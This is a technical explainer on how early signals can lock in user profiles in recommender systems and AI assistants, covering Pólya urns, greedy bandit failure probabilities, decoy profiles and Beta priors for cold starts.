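# Path dependence from early interactions in personalized AI systems

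## What it means for early interactions to lock in a profile

A personalized system is software that adapts what it shows or says to each user. The most familiar kind is the recommender system, which chooses the videos, songs, products or posts in a feed. A newer kind is the AI assistant that keeps notes about a user between conversations. Both work from a *profile*, which is whatever the system stores or has learned about one user, as numbers in a model or as written notes. They build it from *signals*, which are anything the system treats as evidence about the person, such as a click, a watched video or a remark. During the *cold start*, when a user is new, the system has few signals or none but must still choose something to show. Those first signals can continue to determine what the person sees long after better evidence could have replaced them.

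Suppose a woman opens an account with a video service and first clicks on a clip about carp fishing because her father, sitting next to her, wants to see it. She has no interest in fishing, so the click is an *accidental signal*, one that does not reflect the user's lasting interests, but the service records it like any other. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes a *feedback loop* with three stages. Users produce data, the data train a model of what users prefer, and the model picks what to show, which affects what users do next. Here, the click raises the model's estimate of the woman's interest in fishing, and the next morning's feed has several fishing clips in it. She may click one out of mild curiosity, or because it is at the top of the page. The feed has no room for the architecture clips she would have preferred, so her record contains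 nothing about architecture.

*Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) defines the feedback loop by its effect on the data, which make past rankings look better matched to users' preferences than they are. A system can interrupt the loop through *exploration*, showing something in order to learn about it. A system that relies only on *exploitation*, showing what looks best on current evidence, may never find out about the architecture.

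### Path dependence and lock-in

The vocabulary comes from economic history. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) called a sequence of economic changes path-dependent when events far in the past, including chance ones, can strongly affect the eventual outcome. His example was the QWERTY keyboard, which remained the standard although the Dvorak layout, patented in 1936, was arguably faster to type on. Liebowitz and Margolis later disputed that Dvorak was faster. W. Brian Arthur developed the related theory of increasing returns, in which each adoption of a technology makes the next more likely. He worked with Ermoliev and Kaniovskii on urn models of this process (Franchini, 2025, *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*).

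A profile is *path-dependent* if its long-run outcome depends on the order or accidents of early events, even for the same user. *Lock-in* is path dependence that ordinary later use does not undo. It is clearer to treat harm as a separate question, although economists who write about lock-in usually mean getting stuck with something worse than an available alternative. David (1997) makes this separation for markets in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, arguing that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure and that path-dependent models differ in whether they lock in at all.

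### The Pólya urn

The simplest model of path dependence is an urn with one ball labeled A and one labeled B. At each step, we draw a ball at random and return it with another of the same kind. In a personalized feed, A and B are topics, and the balls are the user's past clicks plus one starting credit for each topic. The feed shows each topic in proportion to its share of the balls. The user likes both topics equally, so she is equally likely to click on either when it appears.

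Each run of the urn settles down to a steady share of A, but the share differs from run to run, and in the long run every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025), a textbook, has a short proof. Take $n$ clicks, of which $k$ are on A. The probability of any particular sequence of this kind is

$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}$$

because the denominators run through $2, 3, \dots, n+1$ whatever happens, and the numerators run through $1, \dots, k$ and $1, \dots, n-k$ in some order. There are $n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$ such sequences, and multiplying the two gives $1/(n+1)$ for every $k$. With two clicks, for instance, the chances of two As, two Bs and one of each are all one third. A user choosing freely between two topics she liked equally would have split her clicks half the time.

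*A martingale approach for Pólya urn processes* (2020) shows that the expected share after the next draw equals the present share, so on average the urn keeps any lean it has acquired from early clicks. After a first draw of A, the urn holds two As and one B, and the expected long-run share of A is 2/3. After three draws of A, it is 4/5. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) shows that in an urn with $a$ A balls and $b$ B balls, the long-run share of A has density proportional to $x^{a-1}(1-x)^{b-1}$. Even when the user has no preference between the topics, A therefore ends up with more than half the feed in three runs out of four after one click on A, and in fifteen out of sixteen after three.

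The first click moves the share by 17 percentage points, but the hundredth moves it by less than one. *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* says that the first handful of steps basically determines the long-run behaviour, which slightly overstates their effect. After five clicks that leave four As and three Bs, the eventual share still has a standard deviation of about 17 points. After a hundred clicks with an even split, the standard deviation is about 5 points.

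Changing the urn's rule can change the result considerably. Franchini reviews a recommendation model by Bellina and colleagues. With one user and two items, the chance that the next click goes to an item is proportional to that item's accumulated clicks raised to a power $q$. At $q = 1$ this is the Pólya urn. Below 1 the shares return to half and half, and above 1 one item eventually gets every click. If each item starts with one credit and the first click is on A, the chance that the next click is also on A is 59 percent for $q = 1/2$, 67 percent for $q = 1$ and 80 percent for $q = 2$. The full model also uses similarities between users, so it does not reduce to a single share in this way.

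The linear urn also behaves differently when the user's tastes are unequal. If she is more likely to click on A than on B when each appears, the share of A tends to 1 whatever the first click was. Even a slight preference for A eventually excludes B almost entirely, but this can take a very long time. In the smooth approximation to the urn, if A is 10 percent more likely to get a click, doubling the odds in favour of A takes roughly a thousandfold growth in the number of clicks on B.

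Pemantle describes a related urn, due to Bernard Friedman, which also adds some balls of the colour that was not drawn. Even if each draw adds a thousand balls of the drawn colour and only one of the other, each colour's share converges to exactly one half, but convergence can be very slow. Based on the urn's average drift, an early lean halves once the number of draws has grown 32-fold when the ratio is nine to one. At a thousand to one, the factor is about $10^{150}$, which is too slow to matter in practice. A claim that a profile does or does not lock in therefore needs to specify the number of clicks or weeks within which an early accident should stop mattering.

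### When the system chooses its own evidence

Suppose the same user has a system that receives feedback on every option. Each day she marks one A clip and one B clip as liked or not liked, regardless of which topic the system favours, and the system's estimate for each topic is the average of her marks. If her first mark for A was a mistake, it makes up only a thousandth of the average after a thousand days, and the order of the days doesn't affect the average. As long as her tastes don't change, the estimates approach their true values from any starting point.

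The urn also gives every click equal weight in its tally. Pemantle's survey includes the result that the probability of a sequence of draws depends only on how many there are of each colour, so A, A, B and B, A, A are equally likely and leave identical urns. Unlike in the full-feedback learner, an early click in the urn changes the chances of later clicks. More data therefore tend to repeat an early error in the urn, whereas they dilute it in the full-feedback learner.

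This happens only if the system's own choices determine the data it learns from. Chen and colleagues describe data on user behaviour as observational rather than experimental, because they reflect both the system's decision about what to show and the user's decision about what to click. Learning theory says that a model gets close to the best available one given enough training data, but it assumes that the training data come from the same distribution as the cases on which the model will be judged. Skewed exposure breaks this assumption, so a gap remains however large the data set grows. The absence of a click is also ambiguous. Our user never clicked on architecture because she never had the chance to. Chen and colleagues list several ways to break the loop, including collecting data on randomly chosen items, which is the simplest form of exploration.

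This kind of selection makes lock-in possible but doesn't guarantee it. Franchini cites experiments on social influence in which a less appealing option lost an artificial head start, even though people were following one another's choices. Whether a given system corrects itself depends on how strongly it responds to past clicks and how much the options differ in appeal, both of which have to be measured.

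### The matched-copy test

Records of how users' clicks develop over time cannot, on their own, show whether early interactions locked in the users' profiles or the users had firm tastes from the start. In Pemantle's account of the Pólya urn, the draws have exactly the same statistics as those of a process that picks a number $p$ uniformly between 0 and 1 at the outset and then draws A with probability $p$ every time, independently. A population of indifferent users whose feeds follow the urn therefore leaves click records with the same statistics as a population of users with firm and varied tastes whose feeds have no influence on them.

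A *matched-copy test* avoids this problem by deliberately giving two copies of the same user different early signals and measuring whether their outcomes converge. In the urn, if one copy first clicks on A and the other on B, their expected shares of A are 2/3 and 1/3, and this 33-point gap never closes on average. For the learner with full feedback, the gap shrinks towards zero.

A single pair of copies is weak evidence, though. In the urn, the long-run share among copies with the same first click has a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points, and in one pair out of six, the copy that began with A ends with less A than the other copy. Averaging over 25 independent pairs reduces the standard error of the gap to about 7 points. Running some pairs with identical early signals also helps, because it shows how far copies drift apart by chance.

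*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) models one user whose opinion responds to a recommender. If the user starts with a moderate opinion, the feed can end up dominated by either side, while a strong starting opinion leads to only one side. The range of starting opinions that allows both outcomes shrinks to nothing as the recommendations become unbiased. A test that used only people with strong opinions would therefore miss the path dependence in this model.

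A profile can persist because it is correct. If the woman in the example loves architecture and her feed is still full of it two years later, the profile is right, and a copy of her that never clicked on the carp should have ended up with the same one. Copies can also keep different profiles without anyone being worse off. The indifferent user in the urn example enjoys a feed that is 80 percent A as much as an even one. Showing harm therefore requires evidence that the copies' profiles stay different and, separately, that one of those profiles serves the user less well.

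### Estimates, tastes and habits

If two copies remain different, the difference may lie in the system's estimate of the user, the user's tastes or the user's habits. In the urn model, only the estimate changes, because the user likes A and B equally throughout. *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube* (2023) uses a similar set-up with two types of video. Watching more of one type leads to more recommendations of that type, and following those recommendations leads to watching still more of it.

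Tastes can shift as well. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) argues that understanding the combined effect of the recommender's behaviour and the user's changing preferences requires first understanding each in isolation. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024) models a person's tastes at the next step as a weighted average of their inherent tastes, their current tastes and the item they have just chosen. If those weights are constant at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, a single stray item has a weight of 0.1 at first and about 0.01 ten rounds later. Its effect fades unless the system keeps serving similar items. In this model, a mistaken estimate of a person's tastes can therefore lead to a real change in them, which then makes the estimate look right.

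*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) also models the user's reactions. It treats the user's opinion as a weighted average of an innate opinion and the recommendation received at the start. Under one of the clicking policies it studies, a user who clicks more often in the first block of recommendations keeps clicking more often throughout, which gives the recommendation more weight in that average.

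Users can settle into habits whether or not the system has learned anything. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users. Long-term users kept bringing new kinds of task, but within about five sessions they had settled on two to four ways of phrasing a request. They were far more likely to use an expression later if they had used it in their first five sessions. "Please" appeared in 29 percent of later sessions among people who had used it early and in 2.5 percent among the rest. Across 13 such expressions, the ratio between the two groups ranged from about 6 to 49, compared with roughly 2 for an arbitrary letter of the alphabet.

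It is hard to tell how much of this is path dependence, because a habitually polite person says "please" in the first session and in the fiftieth. Zhu and colleagues fitted a regression that allowed for each user's general tendency and still found a large effect of early use. But such a model assumes that this tendency is unrelated to early use, which is what is in question, and they acknowledge that their data cannot settle questions of cause. The habits could also change. When 246 of the users switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became about as varied as a newcomer's.

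## Working out the chance of getting stuck on an early mistake

The urn in the previous section showed each topic in proportion to its past clicks. A recommender that ranks topics by estimated appeal and shows only the top one reacts much more strongly to early clicks. The standard model for this case is the *bandit*, in which a system repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") and observes only the reward of the one it chose. Here the options are topics, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The *greedy rule* always chooses the option with the highest average reward so far, so it never tries another option just to learn more about it.

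*Regret* measures what a rule loses by not choosing the best option every time. Over $T$ rounds it is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mu^* T - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_{a_t}\Big],$$

where $\mu^*$ is the true click rate of the best topic and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the true click rate of the topic shown in round $t$. For a fixed set of topics, the regret of the best rules grows only with the logarithm of $T$, so the loss per round goes to zero. If a rule has some fixed chance of settling on a worse topic for good, its regret grows in proportion to $T$. Linear regret is therefore the sign of lock-in to look for in this theory.

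### Two topics, one showing each

Suppose a user clicks on 60 percent of the cooking clips she sees and 40 percent of the travel clips. The service shows her one of each and then follows the greedy rule. She ignores the cooking clip with probability 0.4 and clicks on the travel clip with probability 0.4, so both happen with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Cooking then has an average of 0 and travel an average of 1, so the service shows travel. Her early click keeps travel's average above 0 however many later travel clips she ignores, and cooking's average stays at 0 because the service never shows cooking again. Each later round has a 40 percent chance of a click instead of 60 percent, an average loss of 0.2 clicks per round.

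A user who gets stuck this way loses 200 clicks over a thousand rounds. Averaged over all users, the loss is 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032 clicks per round. A wider gap between the topics' click rates makes getting stuck less likely but increases the loss for each user who does. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) uses click rates of 0.9 and 0.1, which give a 0.01 probability of getting stuck. A stuck user then loses 0.8 clicks per round, but the average loss over all users is only 0.008.

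The greedy rule can get stuck on the worse option even without a lucky start, if that option's reward is steady. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, compare an option that always gives a reward of 1/2 with one that gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. After one trial of each, the greedy rule gets stuck on the steady option with probability 1/4. They attribute this to partial feedback. If the learner saw every option's reward in every round, like the full-feedback learner described earlier, greedy choice would work.

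Choosing the highest average, the greedy rule, is a good way to use evidence that someone else has collected evenly. *Decision-Making Under Complete Uncertainty* (Atanasov, Mallmann-Trenn and Seven, 2025) proves that for a single choice among products with the same number of ratings, no other rule improves on the greedy rule's worst-case regret by more than a constant factor. The greedy rule causes trouble in the two-topic example because its choices also determine which evidence comes in next.

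### Why longer trials help less than expected

With $n$ trial showings of each topic, the chance that cooking gets no clicks and travel gets at least one is

$$0.4^n\,(1 - 0.6^n),$$

which is 0.16 for one showing, about 0.050 for three and about 0.009 for five. This suggests that a short trial nearly solves the problem, but it counts only one way of failing.

We can count the others by imagining a list, written in advance, of how the user would respond to every showing of each topic. Each topic then has a running average, which has a lowest point from the end of the trial onwards. The greedy rule ends up on the topic whose lowest point is higher. If that topic is travel, and cooking's average ever falls below travel's lowest point, the service shows only travel from then on. If cooking's average never falls that low while the service is running, the service must already have stopped showing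 cooking.

The probabilities of two other routes are easy to calculate. In the first, neither topic gets a click during the trial, so the service picks at random until one does, and travel gets the first click with probability 0.4. In the second, cooking gets exactly one click during the trial, and travel's average stays above cooking's forever. With five showings each, cooking gets exactly one click with probability 0.077, which leaves its average at 0.2, and travel's average then stays above 0.2 forever with probability 0.62.

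| Trial showings of each topic | Cooking gets no clicks, travel gets some | All three routes together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.256 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 0.058 |

Increasing the showings from one to five divides the first figure by 17 but the total by only about 4.5. These totals are too low because they leave out cases where cooking starts well and then has a bad run. With one showing each, those cases add at most about 0.04, so the full chance of getting stuck is between 0.256 and 0.30.

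Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, worked out how the chance behaves for long trials. In their model, customers arrive one at a time, read all earlier reviews of two products and choose one. If each customer picks the product with the higher average, together they follow the greedy rule. Let $N_0$ be the number of initial samples of each product and $\Delta$ the gap between the products' true averages. The probability that no customer ever chooses the better product is at least

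$$\frac{C_1}{\sqrt{N_0}}\; e^{-C_2 N_0 \Delta^2},$$

where the constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend only on how far the true averages are from 0 and 1. The paper leaves the constants unspecified, so the formula gives the shape of the curve but no actual percentage.

The proof gets the formula by multiplying the probabilities of two independent events. The first is that the better product's average is somewhat below the worse product's true average when the trial ends. An average of $N_0$ samples is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, so this event has a fair chance of happening if the gap is no larger than that. The second is that the worse product's average then stays above the better product's low average forever. The probability of this is at least proportional to the distance between that low average and the worse product's true average, which is again about $1/\sqrt{N_0}$.

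With a hundred trial showings, the chance that every one misses is negligible, at $0.4^{100}$ or about $10^{-40}$. But $1/\sqrt{100}$ is 0.1, so the chance of failure may still be several percent for two topics of similar appeal. That chance falls slowly until $N_0$ reaches about $1/\Delta^2$, which is 25 showings for a gap of 0.2 and 2,500 for a gap of 0.02, and exponentially after that. The failures that remain after a long trial are therefore mostly between topics the user likes almost equally, where being stuck makes each round only slightly worse.

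Banihashem and colleagues also extend the result to more than two options. If one option is better than many equally mediocre ones, the lower bound on the failure probability grows with the number of mediocre options, up to one half, because any of them can keep an average high enough to be chosen over the best one. A user with one strong interest among dozens of lukewarm ones is therefore more exposed to this failure than the two-topic example suggests.

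The system can also get stuck when its *prior*, its assumption before any signal arrives, is accurate for the population. Suppose the prior gives topic 1 an expected click rate 0.1 higher than topic 2. In the Bayesian version of the model, at least 10 percent of users then never see topic 2 under the greedy rule, and some of them would have preferred it.

### Uneven evidence

Testing only one option for longer can increase the risk. Atanasov and colleagues show that, for a single choice between two products rated good or bad, the greedy rule's worst-case expected regret is 1/8 after one rating of each. As one product collects more ratings while the other keeps its single one, the worst case rises towards 1/4.

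Suppose a user clicks on 90 percent of comedy clips and 50 percent of news clips. After one showing of each, the greedy rule picks news with probability 0.3, for an expected loss of 0.12 clicks. If comedy is instead shown a hundred times and news still only once, the expected loss rises to 0.20. The user will almost certainly have skipped some of the comedy clips, which brings comedy's average below 1, so the rule picks news whenever the user clicks on the one news clip, and that happens half the time. The general guarantee that Atanasov and colleagues prove for greedy choice depends only on the option with the fewest observations, so more evidence on the others does not improve it.

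If the choices continue, this mistake corrects itself. The service shows more news, the average for news falls towards 0.5, and the service goes back to showing comedy. Lasting damage occurs when the service has little evidence about the better option. For example, the service might have shown the user who prefers cooking a hundred travel clips before it first tries cooking. If she ignores that one cooking clip, which has probability 0.4, the service never shows her cooking again. With one showing of each topic, the chance of getting stuck was at most 0.30. A long history with one topic thus makes the service more likely to drop a new topic after a single trial, even if the history is perfectly accurate.

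### Mildly optimistic choosers

The greedy rule takes averages at face value. Banihashem and colleagues also consider customers who allow for uncertainty, valuing an option with average $\hat\mu$ after $n$ samples at any number between

$$\hat\mu - \sqrt{\eta/n} \quad\text{and}\quad \hat\mu + \sqrt{\eta/n}.$$

The parameter $\eta$ sets how far a customer's estimate of an option's value may depart from the option's average. At $\eta = 0$, the customer follows the greedy rule. At $\eta = 1$, a customer can value an option with 25 samples up to 0.2 above or below its average. An optimist uses the top of the range, which favours options with little evidence, and a pessimist uses the bottom.

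For any mixture of such customers, the failure probability is at least of order $e^{-O(\eta)}$, so it falls no faster than exponentially in $\eta$. With a long trial and a small gap, the bound also has a factor of about $\sqrt{(1+\eta)/N_0}$. Any fixed $\eta$ therefore leaves a fixed chance of failure, and so linear regret. Optimism still helps a great deal. If everyone is an optimist, the linear part of the regret shrinks exponentially in $\eta$, so the lower bound has the right form. To remove the linear part, $\eta$ must grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as in standard exploration rules. Pessimism gives no protection, and the bound for pessimists is about the same as for the greedy rule.

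A small share of optimists works nearly as well as a whole population of them. If each customer is an optimist with probability $q$, the linear part of the regret is still exponentially small, and the one-off regret from learning grows in proportion to $1/q$. The optimists try the better option often enough to establish its value, and everyone else then follows the evidence. A recommender could, for example, choose optimistically on a random 5 percent of occasions, and its one-off regret would be up to about 20 times as large as if it always did so.

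Users also explore on their own, for example by trying several things in one sitting. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) model people who each make a fixed number of consecutive choices, planned to benefit themselves as much as possible. One of their motivating cases is people repeatedly prompting an AI system, and they suggest treating each new burst of activity by the same person as a new participant. Learning still fails with positive probability in every instance of their main model, however long the bursts are. The model includes a small penalty for each attempt, which stops people from exploring when they have almost nothing to gain.

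### Wrong profiles that predict their own feedback

So far, each topic has had its own average. A real profile links topics, so a click on one changes the estimates for others, which can let a system learn about topics it never shows. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) determine exactly when such links are enough to keep the greedy rule from getting stuck on an early mistake.

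They start from a finite set $\mathcal F$ of candidate reward functions, which correspond here to possible profiles. Each candidate $f$ gives an expected reward $f(a)$ for every option $a$, and one of them, $f^*$, is the true reward function. In each round, the greedy rule finds the candidate with the smallest squared error on the data so far and chooses that candidate's best option. The result depends on two definitions.

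- A suboptimal option $a$ is *self-identifiable* if its true expected reward is enough to reveal that it is suboptimal. In other words, $a$ is suboptimal under every candidate $f$ with $f(a) = f^*(a)$. A problem is self-identifiable if all its suboptimal options are.
- A *decoy* is a candidate $f_{\text{dec}}$ whose best option $a_{\text{dec}}$ is suboptimal in truth, but for which $f_{\text{dec}}(a_{\text{dec}}) = f^*(a_{\text{dec}})$.

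A problem is self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy. In the cooking and travel example, suppose each candidate profile gives each topic a click rate of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. The true profile is 0.6 for cooking and 0.4 for travel. The profile with 0.2 for cooking and 0.4 for travel is a decoy, because it leads the system to recommend travel and gives travel's true click rate. If the system had reason to assume that the two rates add up to 1, a rate of 0.4 for travel would imply 0.6 for cooking, and there would be no decoy.

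The theorem has a half for each case. Let $K$ be the number of options, $T_0$ the number of trial rounds and $\Gamma(f)$ the smallest nonzero difference between $f$ and any other candidate on any option. If the problem is self-identifiable, then for any trial data the greedy rule's expected regret after $t$ rounds is at most

$$T_0 + \left(\frac{K}{\Gamma(f^*)}\right)^2 O(\log t).$$

If there is a decoy and the trial consists of one sample of each option, the greedy rule chooses the decoy's option in every later round with probability at least

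$$e^{-O(K/\Gamma(f_{\text{dec}})^2)}.$$

For the positive half, suppose the greedy rule has chosen a suboptimal option many times. The option's observed average is then very probably within $\Gamma(f^*)/2$ of its true value. Any candidate that is wrong about this option is off by at least $\Gamma(f^*)$, so it fits the data worse than the true profile does, and the greedy rule cannot select it. The selected candidate must therefore be right about this option. By self-identifiability, the option is not that candidate's best, so the greedy rule chooses something else.

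The negative half depends on two unlucky events. The single trial result for every option other than $a_{\text{dec}}$ must fall within $\Gamma(f_{\text{dec}})/2$ of the decoy's prediction, and the average for $a_{\text{dec}}$ must always stay that close to its true value. The decoy then fits every average better than any candidate that disagrees with it, so the greedy rule selects the decoy in every round. The two events are independent because they involve different options, and each has positive probability.

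A decoy is a wrong profile that correctly predicts the feedback on the items it leads the service to show. The service with the decoy profile shows travel clips, predicts that the user will click on 40 percent of them, and is correct. Checking predictions against clicks would reveal no error, because the profile is wrong only about clips that the service does not show. Accurate predictions about recommended items are therefore weak evidence that a profile is right.

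Slivkins and colleagues find that decoys exist for almost all instances of linear bandits, in which an option's value is a weighted sum of its features. Suppose a user's enjoyment of a clip goes up by 0.6 if it is long and down by 0.6 if it is short, and up by 0.3 if it is serious and down by 0.3 if it is light. Long, serious clips are best, scoring 0.9, and long, light ones score 0.3. A profile with a weight of 0.2 for length and −0.1 for seriousness recommends long, light clips and correctly predicts a score of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The profile has the user's weaker preference, for serious clips, backwards, but her reactions to the clips it recommends won't reveal the error. Decoys are just as common if the system assumes only that similar options have similar rewards.

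The proven probability of getting stuck can be tiny, though. With ten options and a smallest difference of 0.1, $K/\Gamma^2$ is 1,000, and a lower bound of the form $e^{-O(1000)}$ is of no practical use. Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that the probability may be very small. But the bound covers every possible structure, so it can be far below the true figure. For two topics and differences of 0.2, the exponent is of order 50, whereas the direct calculation above, with clicks as rewards, gave more than 25 percent. The theorem can show whether a permanent mistake is possible, but estimating how likely it is requires a separate calculation or a simulation.

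### When greedy choice works

Self-identifiable problems are easy for almost any method. Slivkins and colleagues point out that any rule that drops an option once the data show it to be worse will also succeed on them. The more interesting successes of greedy choice come from variety in the situations the system faces.

In a *contextual* bandit, the system sees some information before each choice, such as the time of day or facts about the user. In *Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020) assume that rewards are linear in the features of each option and that these features vary slightly at random from round to round. They prove that a greedy rule which updates in batches does nearly as well as any other algorithm on the same problem, up to logarithmic factors in average regret. Because of the variation, even repeated choices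 of the same option provide information about all the features. The data are rich enough to simulate a shorter run of any other algorithm.

Raghavan and colleagues compare earlier results that needed different assumptions. Kannan and colleagues also rely on small random variations and get regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. Bastani and colleagues get logarithmic regret, but they need contexts so varied that, for any two options, each is better than the other in a constant share of rounds. Slivkins and colleagues explain these successes by showing that sufficiently varied contexts remove all decoys from linear problems. Decoys can return if one option depends on a feature that no other option has, because choosing the other options then provides no information about that feature. They also almost always return if rewards are not linear and the system can assume only that similar cases have similar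 rewards.

Greedy choice also does well if many options are nearly as good as the best. Suppose ten topics have a click rate of 0.6, any number of others have a rate of 0.4, and the service shows each topic once before following the greedy rule. The running average of a topic with a rate of 0.6 has a one in three chance of never falling below 1/2. If at least one of the ten averages never does, the service cannot keep showing a topic with a rate of 0.4 forever, because that topic's average will eventually fall below 1/2. The probability that all ten averages fall below 1/2 at some point is $(2/3)^{10}$, so the chance of ending on a worse topic is at most about 1.7 percent.

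Jedor and colleagues prove a general version. If $N_\varepsilon$ of the $K$ options are within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the greedy rule's regret is at most

$$T e^{-N_\varepsilon \varepsilon^2/2} + 3\varepsilon T + \frac{6K}{\varepsilon} + \sum_k \Delta_k,$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the gap between option $k$ and the best one. The first term covers the possibility that all the near-best options disappoint, and the second is the price of settling for one that is only nearly best. This bound is loose. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it takes about a thousand near-best options to bring the first term below 1 percent of $T$.

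In their experiments, the greedy rule often did better over short horizons than algorithms that explore more, because it settled on a good option while the others were still exploring. The other algorithms do better eventually, but this can take a long time. In one problem with a continuous range of options, the greedy rule had a better guarantee than a near-optimal algorithm for about the first 12,000 rounds. A user who watches ten clips a day would take more than three years to reach that many rounds.

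### Which case a recommender resembles

A recommender that pools data across users has highly varied data from which to learn what users have in common. Thousands of people with different histories see each clip, and their reactions show how its features appeal to different kinds of people. The results on varied contexts apply best here, and a greedy recommender may need little deliberate exploration to learn these shared patterns.

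They offer much less assurance about one person's profile. Raghavan and colleagues note that a round in their model typically corresponds to a new user, so the variety comes from differences between people. A service can learn how a user differs from similar users only from her own behaviour, and her circumstances may not vary much from one visit to the next. Jedor and colleagues doubt more generally that contexts are diverse enough in many practical cases. If a user likes opera far more than similar users do, for qualities no other topic shares, the service is in much the same position as in the two-topic example, and one ignored opera clip could be enough to remove opera from her feed.

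Pooling can still help by ruling out decoys. Suppose data from other users show that people click on their favourite topic at least half the time. If a user clicks on travel only 40 percent of the time, the service can then conclude that travel is not her favourite, even if it has hardly shown her anything else. This works only if she fits the pattern. Someone who rarely clicks on anything may click on travel only 40 percent of the time even though it is her favourite, and once the service allows for such users, it can no longer rule travel out on this basis.

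The number of good options matters at least as much. A feed with thousands of clips probably has many that a given user would enjoy almost equally, so a greedy system is likely to find some of them and lose few clicks by missing the best one. But regret measured in clicks does not include any loss of variety. The risk is greater when a system chooses among a few quite different options, such as brief or detailed answers, because few alternatives are nearly as good as the best. The calculation for two topics is a better guide in such cases.

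## Building a profile from the first few signals

In the cooking and travel example, one ignored clip brought cooking's average down to 0 because the average contained no other evidence. A prior adds some evidence. It also determines what the service shows before the user's first click and how far each early click moves the profile.

### How firmly to hold the first guess

Suppose a service expects a new user to click on 10 percent of cooking clips. It can express this guess as a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a rate. A Beta($a$, $b$) prior has the same effect as $a$ imaginary clicks and $b$ imaginary ignored clips. After $k$ real clicks in $n$ showings, the estimate is

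$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}.$$

The priors Beta(1, 9) and Beta(10, 90) both start at 0.1, but the first has the weight of 10 showings and the second 100. One accidental click moves the weak prior to 2/11, or 0.18, and the strong one only to 11/101, or 0.11. But if the user does like cooking and clicks on five of the first ten clips, the weak prior gives an estimate of 0.30 and the strong one only 0.14.

With this kind of prior, making the estimate more resistant to accidental clicks also makes it slower to learn. It takes $a+b$ showings for the estimate to move halfway from the prior to the user's true rate, which means 10 showings in one case and 100 in the other. An accidental click moves the estimate by $0.9/(a+b+1)$, so making it ten times as resistant to such clicks makes it about ten times as slow to learn.

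The right strength for the prior depends on how much users differ from one another. Beta(1, 9) describes a population whose click rates have a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, and Beta(10, 90) describes one with a standard deviation of 3 points. In the second population, a user who clicks half the time is practically impossible. A service can estimate this spread from its existing users. Setting the strength by the number of existing users would be a mistake, because a million records give a very precise estimate of the average but don't make individuals more alike.

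The shape of the prior matters too. Suppose one user in ten is a cooking fan who clicks on 55 percent of cooking clips, and everyone else clicks on 5 percent. The average click rate is again 0.1, but the service now has to work out which group the user belongs to.

| Prior | After one accidental click | After that click and five ignored clips | After five clicks in ten showings, with no accident |
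|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 9) | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Beta(10, 90) | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Two groups | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

With the two-group prior, the estimate shifts most after the accident, but it also recovers fastest and reflects a real interest soonest. This works only if users fall into such groups, and someone who clicks on 25 percent of cooking clips fits neither.

### Whose behaviour supplies the first guess

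The simplest approach is for a service to assume that a new user resembles the average user and start with popular items. Xu, Deng and Mela (2022), in *A Scalable Recommendation Engine for New Users and Items*, tested this on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, by treating 200 users as new. Over 40 rounds, popular films got an average rating of 3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for random films. Popular items are therefore a fairly safe start, but they give everyone the same initial profile, and the resulting clicks make those items look even more popular. Liu, Weis and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, describe the resulting bias as recommending popular items too often and relevant niche items too rarely.

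Random items avoid this bias, but they are a slow way to find a narrow interest. If a user likes one topic in fifty, ten clips on randomly chosen topics have only an 18 percent chance of including it.

A demographic prior assumes that the new user resembles people of a similar age, location or occupation. Xu and colleagues represent user $i$ by a short vector of tastes $u_i$ and item $j$ by a vector $v_j$ of the same length, and they predict the user's response to the item from the product of the two. From existing users, they learn how tastes go with demographic facts. Their estimate for a new user is

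$$\bar u_i = \Sigma_i\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{j\in S_i}\mu_{ij}v_j+\frac{1}{\sigma_d^2}\sum_p d_{ip}w_p\right).$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of items the user has responded to, $\mu_{ij}$ is the response, $d_{ip}$ is the user's value on demographic variable $p$, and $w_p$ links that variable to tastes. The noise variances $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma_d^2$ set the weight of each kind of evidence, and the matrix $\Sigma_i$ scales the result according to how much evidence there is. Before the first response, the first sum is empty and demographics determine the estimate. Each response adds a term to the first sum while the second stays fixed, so demographics act like the imaginary showings in a Beta prior.

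Xu and colleagues tested the system on a simulated grocery site with 3,542 real products. They gathered training data from 531 people. Another 847 then filled in a survey and made three weekly shopping trips. With the full system, participants bought 3.91 percent of the products on the first page of each category. This fell to 3.63 percent without exploration and 3.29 percent without demographics and product attributes. Over three trips, the starting information increased purchases more than exploration did.

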